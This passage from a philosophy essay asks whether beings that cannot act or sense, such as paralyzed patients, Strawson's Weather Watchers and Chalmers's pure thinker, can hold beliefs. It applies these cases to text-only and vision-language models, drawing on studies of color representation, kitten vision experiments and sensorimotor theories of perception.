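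One possible reply, that he is still disposed to try to move, is hard to confirm. When Chaudhary and colleagues asked their patient to try, the electrodes picked up no consistent signal, though he may have been trying in a way they could not detect. But he demonstrably kept something more general than a readiness to move particular limbs. Once he had a way of getting a beer, he asked for one. Nachev and Hacker, who are skeptical about the scans, accept that a prosthesis can in principle replace any part of the body through which people express their thoughts.

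Dispositionalists who also count private reactions can more easily explain how a paralyzed person has beliefs. Even the versions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call narrow, which leave out conscious experiences, can include dispositions to enter other mental states. A paralyzed man who believes there is beer in the fridge will conclude that his guests can have some, and drawing that conclusion counts toward his having the belief. Paralysis is therefore a serious problem only for theories on which belief consists of dispositions to move.

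### Is imagining tennis an action?

Someone who thinks belief requires action could also argue that these patients do act. The woman in the scanner imagined playing tennis when told to and stopped when told to stop, so her imagining seems to be something she did.

Drayson points out that having an image in mind is sometimes an intentional action and sometimes not. If someone asks you to picture a lemon, the lemon may appear before you have decided anything. Drayson argues that Owen's scans fit either possibility, because the brain activity might look the same in both. The woman's activity was sustained for 30 seconds, which makes it less likely that the images simply came to her. Monti's patient is even harder to explain that way, because he had to choose the right image to answer correctly. Nachev and Hacker deny that imagining an action is itself an action, but accept that it can be voluntary.

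Suppose that doing something in one's mind is an action. The patients then show only that belief can exist without bodily movement, not that it can exist without any action. The woman who wakes during surgery presumably also does things in her mind, such as counting the seconds or trying to stay calm. But if belief requires no more action than this, almost anyone who can think meets the requirement. The requirement also doesn't quickly rule out a text-only model. A model that writes out several steps of reasoning before it answers does something that at least resembles thinking a problem through. Whether this is a mental act depends on whether the model has a mind, which is what we wanted to find out.

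### When missing behavior has an excuse

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) explains why paralysis hardly affects our judgment of what someone believes. Each belief has a stereotype, which is what someone who holds it would typically do, think and feel. A person has the belief if they match the stereotype well enough, and some mismatches don't count against them. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but his voice would set off a bomb. If he says nothing to a thirsty guest, we don't conclude that he has forgotten the beer. But if he could speak safely and told the guest there was no beer, and he wasn't lying and hadn't misunderstood, we would start to doubt that he believed there was any.

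Schwitzgebel calls the first kind of mismatch excused, and he treats physical incapacity as one of the clearest excuses. An excused mismatch is usually narrow. Joe still thinks about his beer, and he would offer it if someone defused the bomb. His flat denial, by contrast, leads us to expect that he will fail to match the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could turn this distinction into a strict rule, but we apply it to people all the time.

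In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel contrasts the paralyzed person with someone who feels passionately sure of something but, for no reason, has no inclination to say it or act on it. We readily credit the paralyzed person with the belief but hardly know what to make of the other person.

When Owen's first results appeared, the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache asked why the woman made no deliberate movements if she was conscious, given that her motor pathways were undamaged, The Psychologist reported. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo and colleagues found a possible answer in another patient who followed commands only in the scanner. The patient had damage to fibers between the thalamus, deep in the brain, and the motor cortex. Healthy volunteers used this connection when they moved a hand but not when they imagined moving it. Damage of this kind would explain how someone could imagine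 playing tennis on command but be unable to move deliberately.

### Does a text-only model have an excuse?

A text-only model never goes to the fridge either, but it has no body, and one could say that this excuses it just as paralysis excuses the man with ALS. Unlike him, the model never had the ability to move, but that doesn't seem to matter, since Schwitzgebel extends the excuse even to Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imagined beings who were never able to act at all.

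An excuse such as paralysis stops missing behavior from counting against a belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is there. A boulder can't move either, and that gives us no reason to think it has beliefs. Schwitzgebel excuses the Weather Watchers because they have the thoughts and experiences that go with belief, and he adds that without these there would be no reason to regard them as believers. There is likewise a great deal of evidence that the patients have beliefs, including their human brains, their answers in the scanner and, in most cases, years of ordinary life. For a text-only model, the evidence is the text it produces and whatever researchers can find in its internal states. The model's inability to move doesn't weaken that evidence if it is good or make up for it if it is poor.

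If doctors could repair the paralyzed man's nerves, he would go to the fridge when he wanted a beer, perhaps after some practice. It is much less clear what the corresponding repair would be for a text-only model. An engineer could connect it to a motorized body, but the network has never learned to control one, and nothing we know about it suggests that it wants a beer. If she had to train it for months before it acted sensibly, she might be giving it new dispositions rather than uncovering old ones. The patient might need practice too, but he would be learning a new way to pursue wants he already had. The model's lack of a body therefore looks more like a missing capacity than a blocked one, unless the model turns out to need very little training.

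Like the translator who smelled the milk, the patients still have their senses. The man with ALS can hear his son come into the room and feel that his eyes are dry. So we cannot use his case or hers to answer Shanahan's complaint that a chatbot cannot look into the pot.

A model's lack of a body does not excuse contradictions in what it says, since language is its one means of expression. If Bauby had blinked out that the window was open and a minute later, for no apparent reason, that it was shut, his paralysis would have explained why he didn't go and close it, but not why he contradicted himself. Likewise, the lack of a body does not explain why a chatbot tells one user that the ice is safe and another that it isn't.

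## Imagined thinkers who have never acted

Philosophers have had to imagine thinkers with no history of action. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), described a species called the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground on their planet and take a great interest in the local weather. They have no limbs, voices or eyelids, and they cannot act in any way. One of them might still see clouds building up in the west, believe that rain is coming, hope that it will miss her, and feel glad when the sun comes out.

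Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson was attacking neobehaviorism, Strawson's term for the view that desires are inseparable from dispositions to act in ways other people could observe. Mental acts such as doing sums in one's head don't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a view of this kind as the most widely held theory of desire. On its more careful version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. If that is right, Weather Watchers don't want sunshine. They would have no beliefs either on Stalnaker's definition, which also requires dispositions to act.

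A behaviorist could complain, as Davidson did about Arthur the superdog, that the description of the Weather Watchers assumes what it is meant to prove. But a real case comes close to theirs. The woman who wakes up during surgery lies there hoping that it will soon be over. If she stayed like that for a year, she would presumably go on hoping. The remaining difference between her and the Weather Watchers is that she was once able to move.

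To test whether a thinker's past matters, Chalmers mentions a kind of case from a 1966 article by Peter Unger, in which a being comes into existence exactly like someone who has lost their senses, though it never had any. A similar case can test whether past action matters. Suppose that an exact copy of the man with ALS appeared this morning, thinking that beer is best cold. The copy has never opened a fridge, but everything in its head matches what is in his. If the copy believes that beer is best cold, then having such a belief doesn't require a history of action, though that may be how people come to have it. Some philosophers would deny that the copy is thinking about beer at all, because nothing connects its thoughts with any actual beer. But this objection concerns contact with the world in general, and receiving beer through a feeding tube might do as much to meet it as getting one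 from the fridge.

### Wanting what no action could bring about

Ordinary people also want things they can do nothing about. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, gives the example of a mother who wants her child to apologize without any prompting from her. Anything she did to bring this about would spoil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the examples of people who wish they had never been born, and people who want a committee to decide in their favor regardless of what they do. Defenders of the action-based theory can reply that these are wishes, not desires, or that these people do have dispositions to act but that reasonable people seldom act on them.

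Milligan responds to the first reply. Nobody would call a bereaved man's desire to have his wife back a mere wish, although no action could fulfil it. But grief makes people do things, so his desire may still come with dispositions to act. Milligan therefore looks for a serious desire that leads to no action. Suppose your best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. You have no interest in Torter, but you want your friend to be right, and once you understand the paper, this means wanting Torter to be H₂O. You can't change what Torter is made of, and you don't lie awake over it. Milligan says that such a desire has a "borrowed seriousness", which comes from the friendship.

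The second reply is harder to answer. A woman who regrets something in her past would presumably change it if she came to believe that she could, so perhaps she is disposed to change it now and the disposition only lacks a trigger. Milligan adopts Strawson's rule that a trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if somebody first arranged them into a copy of him, but it would be silly to say the heap is disposed to applaud.

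Milligan adds his own rule that the trigger can't include a change in what someone thinks desirable or in which actions they think would work. Otherwise we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it a good idea. On Milligan's view, someone who would act only after such a change has at most a disposition to acquire a disposition. He cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the opposing view that this distinction is a quibble. Milligan answers that we rely on it whenever we judge character, because someone who could become a murderer is not yet murderous.

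Milligan's rule seems too strict about means. Suppose a thief wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. If someone told her the number, she would open it at once. Most of us would say she was disposed to open it all along, whereas Gandhi would have had to become a different sort of man. If so, the regretful woman may have her disposition after all. The case of the Weather Watchers doesn't depend on this point, because Strawson's own rule covers them.

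A Weather Watcher already thinks and hopes, so giving her legs is a much smaller change than assembling a person from a heap of chemicals. The two cases are still comparable, because a surgeon who gave her legs would have to decide how to connect them. If he connected her hope for sunshine to muscles that carried her into the shade, she would walk into the shade. What she did afterwards would depend partly on his choices, so it would be poor evidence of what she was disposed to do before. Repairing a paralyzed man's nerves would only restore old connections, and Milligan agrees that such a man keeps his dispositions.

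### Weather Watchers who feel nothing

Strawson denied that wanting is a disposition to act. He thought that it was bound up with pleasure and displeasure, so that a Weather Watcher counts as wanting sunshine roughly because she would enjoy it. Roughley agrees with him about action, but thinks that Strawson, who warned other philosophers not to assume that every being acts on its wants as we do, makes a similar mistake by assuming that every being enjoys what it wants as we do.

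Most human wants are for means to something else, and we often expect no pleasure from the means. A man who takes cold showers for his health wants to take them, though he may hate every one. Being disposed to enjoy something also isn't enough for wanting it. There are probably foods you have never heard of that you would love, but you don't want them now.

Roughley suggests instead that to want something is to have the attitude expressed by "Let it be the case that...", an idea from Anthony Kenny. Acting and feeling pleased are typical symptoms of this attitude, but a being could have it without either. Roughley calls such beings the Disaffected Weather Watchers. They can no longer feel pleasure or displeasure, but they still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. Roughley admits that this practice would be strange and seemingly pointless, and that we might not call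 it "wanting" in everyday speech.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder reaches a similar result from neuroscience. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive learning from rewards, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want things. It is unclear whether chatbots want anything on this theory. Engineers train them with rewards, but a separate program usually computes the reward, and the chatbot's own representations may not drive the learning.

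According to Roughley, the ability to believe is the only one the Weather Watchers need in order to want things. To want the sun to be shining, they need some idea of what it is for something to be the case. Believing arguably doesn't require wanting, since a Weather Watcher who no longer cared about the weather at all could still look up and believe that it was raining. If that is right, Stalnaker's two definitions, which depend on each other, describe creatures like us and not belief in general.

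She is also a clearer example of belief without action than the patients in the scanner. They imagined tennis or chose an answer, which one could call a mental action. Someone who sees rain usually comes to believe that it is raining without doing anything, even in her mind.

### What a dispositionalist can say

Some philosophers hold that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action, whether or not it ever does. This view explains how a paralyzed man can still want a beer. His state is of a kind that normally leads people to get one, just as a heart that has stopped is still an organ for pumping blood. The view can't explain how the Weather Watchers could have desires, because none of their states ever had the function of producing action, unless perhaps they descend from ancestors who could move.

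An interpretationist is in a similar position. Davidson's interpreter would have no behavior to work from, but Lewis's could at least start with what happens inside the Weather Watchers when it rains.

A strict dispositionalist can deny that the Weather Watchers believe anything. She would have to say that a creature that sees a black cloud, pictures the downpour and dreads it has only sensations, images and feelings. That position is consistent, but if the creature also concludes that the ground will be wet by evening, it is hard to see what more it would need in order to have a belief.

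The other option is to say that the belief consists in these inner reactions, which lets Schwitzgebel excuse the Weather Watchers for doing nothing. On his account, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, so believers can lack all the outward ones if they have enough of the others. He also thinks that a missing inner reaction is harder to excuse. If Joe believed that there was beer in his fridge, for example, it would be hard to explain why he felt no surprise at finding none.

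On this account, one of the dispositions that go with believing it will rain is the disposition to conclude that the ground will get wet. But that conclusion is another belief, so we must also ask what makes it one. Schwitzgebel holds that chains of such dispositions must ultimately lead to behavior or conscious experience. For a Weather Watcher, they can lead only to experience. Without experience, her states would lead only to one another, and on this account nothing would make any of them a belief.

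Strawson would not have objected to this result. He defined a mental being as one capable of experience, and held that nothing else has mental properties. Humans need a mind to sort circles from squares, but if a machine that does this experiences nothing, Strawson counts nothing about it as mental. He admitted that this was an intuition, not an argument, and allowed that some future machine might have experiences. So the Weather Watchers can help answer the objection that a text-only model cannot believe anything because it cannot act, but Strawson, who invented them, would still want to know whether the model experiences anything.

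### The floating man

The Weather Watchers can't act on the world, but they can see the rain. In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna described a man who can neither act on the world nor sense it. The man comes into existence all at once, fully grown, floating in air too still for him to feel. His eyes are covered, and his arms and legs are spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought that this man would not know that he had limbs, or that anything else existed, but would be certain that he himself existed.

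On a common reading, Avicenna meant the floating man to show that the self is distinct from the body. Others used the thought experiment to argue about thinking. In the thirteenth century, Matthew of Aquasparta took it to show that a person can be conscious of himself without knowing anything through the senses. But as Chalmers points out, the floating man does have senses. He would see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may feel his own posture or his stomach. He could also bend an elbow. At most, the thought experiment suggests that one can think without using one's senses.

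Chalmers wants a case without any senses because of the argument that language models don't think, since thought requires the capacity to sense and they lack it. He calls the premise about thought, extended to any possible thinker, the sense-thought thesis: necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time had the capacity to sense then or earlier. Thinking includes believing, and sensing includes feeling one's own body. Chalmers says that his arguments work just as well if we replace the capacity to sense with a capacity to sense and move. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted such a thesis for human beings but not for every thinker, since they held that some minds, such as angels, thought without senses.

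A single possible exception would refute the thesis. Chalmers proposes a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. As far as he knows, no human has ever been one. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes cite as an example, could touch, smell and taste, and was not born deaf or blind. A child born with no senses would very probably never learn to think. Chalmers therefore asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

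Chalmers doesn't say which proof it finds, but Euclid's would do. Suppose that *p*₁ to *pₙ* were all the primes there are, and consider the number

$$N = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + 1.$$

Dividing *N* by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so *N* has a prime factor that is not on the list. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, for example, *N* is 31, which is itself prime. No step in this proof depends on what anything looks or feels like.

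### From conceivable to possible

We can apparently conceive of such a being without contradiction. Chalmers argues that whatever seems conceivable in this way is possible, unless we find what he calls a defeater. The defeater that worries him most is a hidden essence. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but water turned out to be H₂O, so they had at best conceived of something that looked like water. Perhaps thinking will likewise turn out to be a process that involves the senses. The imagined AI system would then be doing something only superficially similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so tied to human beings, and says a system that schminked would be on a par with one that thought.

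Chalmers considers five theories that might supply a defeater:

- *All concepts consist partly of sensory experiences or representations.* This is plausible for the concept of red, he replies, and much less so for the concept of two. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who defends such a view of human concepts, allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind.
- *All thought depends partly on relations to the thinker's surroundings.* Hilary Putnam made a good case for this about thoughts of water, but his case doesn't carry over to the thought that two plus two is four.
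- *All thinking involves tools outside the head, such as notebooks.* Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that some thinking does. Their argument compared outside tools with processes inside the head, so it assumed that some thinking doesn't involve tools.
- *All thinking involves the body.* Recent reviews of the evidence favor the weaker claim that some thinking does.
- *All thinking involves motor action.* Here too the evidence favors "some". Chalmers grants that arithmetic may require mental action, but he sees little reason to think that it requires being able to move.

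In each case there is decent evidence that some thinking has the feature, but little evidence that all thinking must have it. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers "all" from "some". But nearly all the evidence about bodies and movement comes from creatures that have both, so we can learn little from it about what a being with neither could do. Chalmers says his arguments are far from conclusive and accepts that someone may discover a hidden essence of thought.

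Davidson's argument from triangulation would be a sixth defeater if it worked. A pure thinker has never triangulated with anybody, and doesn't meet even Montminy's weaker condition of being able to. The argument would exclude all of a pure thinker's thoughts, including those about arithmetic. It has the same weaknesses that Davidson's critics found when he applied it to dogs.

#### How much conceivability can carry

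People can seem to conceive of things that are impossible. A child who has just learned about primes may easily suppose that there is a largest one, though Euclid's proof shows that there couldn't be. Under Chalmers's principle, the proof counts as a defeater. But the child knew of no defeater before she saw the proof, and she would still have been wrong to conclude that a largest prime was possible. Similarly, if we know of no defeater for pure thinkers, that is a good reason to believe they are possible only if we would probably have found a defeater by now if there were one. It is hard to be sure that we would have, because thinking is so poorly understood.

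It is also unclear what we conceive of when we imagine the AI system. A program that checks proofs can go through every step of Euclid's argument, and many people would say that it judges nothing. To conceive of a pure thinker, we have to imagine that the system takes each step to be true. We can add that to the description, but someone who thinks that taking a thing to be true partly consists in being ready to act on it will find the addition contradictory. She doesn't need a defeater, because the case never seemed conceivable to her.

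The argument therefore works best against people who can already conceive of pure thinkers, and whose only reason for assuming that thought needs senses was that all the thinkers they know of have them. It gives a committed dispositionalist no new reason to change her mind. The Weather Watchers are a harder case for her, because their inner lives are so much like ours.

### What such a being could think about

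Chalmers supposes that a pure thinker would be conscious and would experience its own thinking. It could then think "I think, therefore I am". It could also use general concepts such as object, part, cause, law, chance and truth to form thoughts about a world outside itself, for instance that something causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it might even develop a small science to explain the patterns in it.

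A pure thinker would lack the full concept of red, pain or loudness. Chalmers compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who has lived in a black and white room and learned every physical fact about color but has never seen color. It might understand a bicycle as a problem in mechanics, but it would not know how to ride one. It couldn't think "that one" about anything in front of it. It could do the mathematics of space, but perhaps it could not fully grasp what the mathematics describes. It may grasp time more easily, since its thoughts come one after another. Chalmers calls such a being a largely structuralist thinker, meaning that it mostly grasps how things in the outside world are related rather than what they are like.

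So a pure thinker could not believe that it is raining. It has no contact with water, so by Putnam's argument it has no concept of water, and it has never felt anything wet. It could at best suppose that there is some stuff with a certain structure that moves according to certain laws. It could have almost none of the beliefs that philosophers usually discuss, such as beliefs about rain, beer in the fridge and cats up trees. A Weather Watcher would lack some practical concepts because it cannot act, but it could have all of these beliefs if it had seen beer and cats. Being unable to sense therefore limits what a thinker can believe far more than being unable to act does.

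### What words add

A text-only language model is not strictly a pure thinker, because it takes in and produces text. Its text input counts as a sense if any input from the outside world does, but arguably not if a sense requires rich experience or a picture-like form of representation. Chalmers therefore compares language models with a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. It receives words as digital symbols or by a sort of telepathy, so it neither hears nor reads them as we do.

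| Could it think about... | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic and logic? | Yes | Yes |
| itself? | Yes | Yes |
| the laws of nature? | It could guess at them | It could learn them from others |
| Barack Obama, or water? | Only as whatever fits some abstract description | Yes, through other people's words |
| red, pain or loudness? | At most their structure | Partly, by relying on people who have felt or seen them |
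| riding a bicycle? | In theory, but without knowing how | The same, with better information |

The largest gain is in thoughts about particular people and substances. Chalmers argues that a thinker/talker could come to think about Obama from what people write about him, much as Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a model's words can refer. If so, two physically identical thinker/talkers on different planets could be thinking about different liquids when they used the word "water". Ostertag's doubts about Mandelkern and Linzen's view also apply here.

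A thinker/talker could also use other people's words to think about particular things it can't see. If somebody who can see a person tells it "That person is hungry", it can think about that person too. It could even ask whether the pot is full of water and believe the answer. Shanahan would say that it still hadn't looked. But it would have found out about the pot from someone who had, just as a judge learns most of what she needs to know about a burglary from witnesses.

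Asking is an action, however, so a being that can talk is no longer an example of a thinker who never acts. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses beyond text does not by itself show that a language model can't think or understand. He does not claim that a model is a thinker/talker, which would require it to do both. He leaves open several other reasons for doubt, including that language models may lack consciousness or communicative intentions, or that thought may require biology.

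Someone could weaken the argument from the senses by agreeing that thought without senses is possible but still claiming that nothing *learns* to think without them. That is probably true of children. Avicenna's floating man comes into existence fully grown, and we can imagine a pure thinker that already has its concept of two, but a language model starts with random weights and has to get whatever it has from training. We can't find out whether text is enough for a model to learn to think by imagining thinkers that start out complete. We would do better to examine what networks trained on text have learned.

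## Models that see but do not act

Networks trained only on text learn a fair amount about how colors look. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues took the lists of numbers that represent color words in such models and compared them with people's judgments of which colors look alike. One way to score a comparison like this is to go through every pair of colors *i* and *j*, note how far apart the model's numbers are and how different the colors look to people, and compute the correlation:

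$$r = \operatorname{corr}\big(d_{\text{model}}(i,j),\; d_{\text{people}}(i,j)\big).$$

Ten colors give 45 pairs. If a model puts orange near red and far from blue, as people do, and also matches people on the other pairs, the correlation *r* is close to 1. Abdou and colleagues found a partial match.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this result alongside a 2022 study of GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick. Computer screens mix red, green and blue light in amounts from 0 to 255, so a pure red is (255, 0, 0). Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the numbers and names of some reddish colors, and it could then match the numbers of blue colors with their names. GPT-3 might have memorized a color table from the web, so the researchers also used rotated color spaces, which change the numbers but keep the relations between colors. In a similar test with directions, GPT-3 received grids of zeros containing a single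 1. After examples of only north and east, it could also tell when the 1 was in the south or west.

People blind from birth can know all these relations without knowing what red looks like, and they still have many beliefs about color. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how likely two things of the same kind are to share a color. Both groups thought it likely for fire trucks and less likely for pants. Some blind participants believed that polar bears are black, which would help the bears absorb heat. That is false of the fur, though true of the skin underneath, but it is still a belief about color.

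### What text leaves out

Text is a worse guide to touch and movement. Psychologists have asked people to rate how strongly they experience the thing a word stands for through each sense, and how much they use each part of the body to deal with it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 report that language models agree well with human ratings on other matters but less well on sensory and motor ones. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found much the same pattern, with models doing well on emotion, for example. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) also reports the lag, and attributes it to the models' lack of direct interaction with the physical world. That may be right, but the lag may also arise because writers seldom mention things their readers already know, such as how a cup feels in the hand.

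*The Grounding Gap* reports a different shortfall, in how models treat abstract concepts. Its experiments repeated, with 21 language models, two studies in which people had listed properties of concepts. The models' lists differed a good deal from people's. When the models instead rated the concepts on the relevant dimensions, their answers were much closer to people's. So the models could often recognize a connection between a concept and experience that they did not bring up themselves.

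Images should help with some of this. Trott reports a 2018 study of a model that used a large body of text and Google's images to predict which words people find similar. It did best on concrete words when it relied mainly on images, and on abstract words when it relied mainly on text. A photograph gives little information about weight or smell, but *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough. People can often guess from a picture that a frying pan is heavy, but most of them have lifted one before.

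### How a picture becomes input

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text but does not move anything. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. All its later computation works on these lists, so it can process a picture alongside the words if engineers can turn the picture into lists of the same length.

In a common design, a program cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three color values per pixel, is a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list, *x*, by a table of learned weights, *W*, and adds a list *p* that marks the patch's place in the picture:

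$$e_i = W x_i + p_i.$$

A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 lists of numbers. A separate image network usually then combines information across patches, since one patch may contain only part of a cup's handle. Another learned step converts the results into embeddings that the language model can use. The model receives these in one sequence with the embeddings of the user's question and predicts the next token as before. Engineers train the system on pictures paired with text, such as captions, so it learns to associate patches that show a cup with the word "cup".

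### A cup at the edge of a table

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a blue cup with a third of its base over the edge of a table. The model can register the cup's color, its position and the stone floor below, and write that the cup might fall. It might even work out that an evenly weighted cup stays put until more than half of its base is over the edge, because its center of mass is above the table until then.

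A photograph of a cup may not show whether the cup is full, is glued down or has a heavy handle on the far side, or whether it has broken since the picture was taken. A person in the room could settle most of this by picking the cup up. A model can ask the user to nudge the cup and send another picture, but then the user does the checking.

Still, a photograph supplies something that a written report does not. Suppose the user was photographing a birthday cake and never noticed the cup in the corner. The model could then be the first to register that it was near the edge. With a written report, somebody has to notice the cup before the model can learn about it, but here the information came from the cup by way of light and a camera. This is inward world contact that doesn't depend on anybody's belief about the cup. It also goes some way toward answering Shanahan's complaint about the pot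 of water, since a model with a picture taken from above can report whether the pot is full. (Somebody still has to walk over with the camera.)

Video would show the model what happens next, but watching can mislead in a way that intervening does not. Imagine one clip from each of many homes, half of which have a cat. Cats bat cups around, so the cup starts at the edge of the table in 80% of the clips with cats and 20% of the others. It ends up on the floor in 50% of the clips with cats and 10% of the others, wherever it started. Among cups that start at the edge, the share that fall is

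$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2} = 42\%.$$

The same calculation for cups that start in the middle gives 18%. A viewer might conclude that being at the edge makes these cups fall. Someone who went into the homes and placed the cups at random would find that 30% fell from either position, because the cats caused all the falls.

A viewer who noticed the cats could sort the clips and avoid the mistake. Videos also show people pushing, lifting and dropping things, so a model can learn from interventions that others make. But it can't choose the intervention that would resolve its uncertainty.

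### One kitten walks and the other rides

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that seemed to show that animals need to act to learn to see. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked in a harness and pulled the other in a gondola, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) gives the schedule as three hours a day for eight weeks. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface close beneath one side and an apparent drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but the riders showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

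A vision-language model is rather like the kitten in the gondola, since others' movements determine what it sees. But the experiment may not show that the gondola kittens saw badly. Prinz (2006) points out in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* that once they were free, they could walk around and respond to objects, though clumsily. Perhaps they saw the drop but had too little experience of walking near edges to know what it meant for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* adds that riding in the gondola may have disrupted an inborn tendency to put out a paw toward a surface.

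In one follow-up meant to rule out alternative explanations, Held's group had each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. A general lack of practice at walking can't explain the failure, because each kitten used the same legs in both tests. But the kittens might still have failed to connect what the second eye saw with what their legs should do, which is close to Prinz's explanation.

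Boredom may also explain why the riders failed the cliff test. A later team gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads. None of these kittens could walk during the sessions, yet they passed the test. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply that the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how their own movements changed what they saw. If the riders failed because they weren't paying attention, the comparison with a model doesn't hold, because training adjusts a model's weights for dull pictures as well as interesting ones.

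Froese and Ortiz-Garin also discuss a virtual reality version with mice, whose visual cortex developed normally only if their own movements controlled the view. But the other mice still moved, so what they saw kept changing in ways that didn't match their movements. This mismatch may have done more harm than the lack of control. It can't arise in a vision-language model, because the model doesn't move.

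To separate control from such clashes, Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each person held a device that turned its distance from an object into vibration, and a bar joined the two devices. One person moved the bar while the other let their hand move with it. They had to judge which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm across, was wider. People were right roughly 70% of the time, and the experiment gave no evidence that perception depended on controlling the movement. However, several participants said they had used strategies that did not involve perceiving objects in space, which makes the result less clear.

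### Whether seeing is a kind of acting

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world that depends on knowing how our movements would change what our senses take in. They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster mixes up the cables, so that the screens and dials no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms. O'Regan and Noë think the brain faces a similar task, because a nerve signal is visual due to the rules by which it changes, not anything in the signal itself. For example, the view expands as we walk forward and goes blank when we blink, while blinking doesn't affect sounds.

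For the cup, one such rule concerns depth. If you move your head 10 cm to the side, a cup one meter in front of you shifts by about 5.7 degrees, and a wall three meters away shifts by about 1.9 degrees. In a photograph, the cup and the wall would shift together. On this theory, seeing the cup as a solid thing in front of a wall partly consists in knowing how such movements would change the view.

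Some of the evidence comes from blind people who use a camera that converts its picture into a pattern of touch on the back or tongue. After practice, many of them report objects in front of them instead of sensations on the skin. In the early experiments, only people who controlled the camera learned to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers another explanation, that people who didn't control the camera didn't know how it was moving and so couldn't tell anything about the scene. People watching video from a camera someone else is holding can often work out how it is moving, and perhaps a model could learn to do so too.

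Prinz accepts that movement affects what we see, but denies that it is part of seeing. A motion-sensitive light comes on only when something moves, yet the movement is not part of the light. He also notes that two perfumes can smell different without requiring us to act differently. His strongest evidence is that damage to the systems that control movement leaves perception intact, including in infants with muscle atrophy, who understand space as well as other infants do. Aizawa (2019), in *Is perceiving bodily action?*, likewise argues that research on paralysis strongly challenges the claim that perceiving is bodily action. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) argued that earlier objections of this kind expose limits in Noë's theory but do not refute the view that perception and action are strongly interdependent.

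Paralysis counts heavily against any theory that perceiving consists of actual movement. It counts less against O'Regan and Noë, because a paralyzed woman may still know how a cup's appearance would change if she moved her head. A vision-language model that has processed many pictures of cups from different angles might also predict how a cup would look from the left. But that prediction would be about moving a camera, and O'Regan and Noë's rules are about the perceiver's own movements, which the model doesn't have. If Prinz is right, this doesn't matter, because a person can learn a cup's shape by sitting still while somebody else turns it.

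### Belief, content or more data

Images certainly add data. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 color values, each of which takes up about as much space as one letter of text. A thousand English words run to about 6,000 characters, so by this crude count a small picture is worth about 25,000 words. (Neighboring pixels are so alike that most of this is repetition.)

This extra data does not necessarily make a model think better. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 came in a text-only version and one that also took images. Chalmers (2023), in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, reports that the two usually got equal or very similar scores on tests such as law school exams. That comparison is now dated, and it concerned tasks that text already covers well. Chalmers expected the boost from images to disappear entirely if the text-only version received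 the same information, with every picture spelled out in text. He concludes that images may carry more data without allowing a higher level of thinking than text can.

Exam scores don't show whether images change what a model's states are about, however. Given a photograph of a cup, the model can pick out that particular cup without anyone describing it. The user can point to the same cup and correct the model if it calls the cup a bowl, so something like Davidson's triangle now includes an object outside the text. If the user sends pictures from several angles and in different light, the model goes on treating them as pictures of the same cup even though the pixels are very different, which counts against the objection that it responds only to pixels. If the model has beliefs at all, this is a good reason to think that some of them are about cups.

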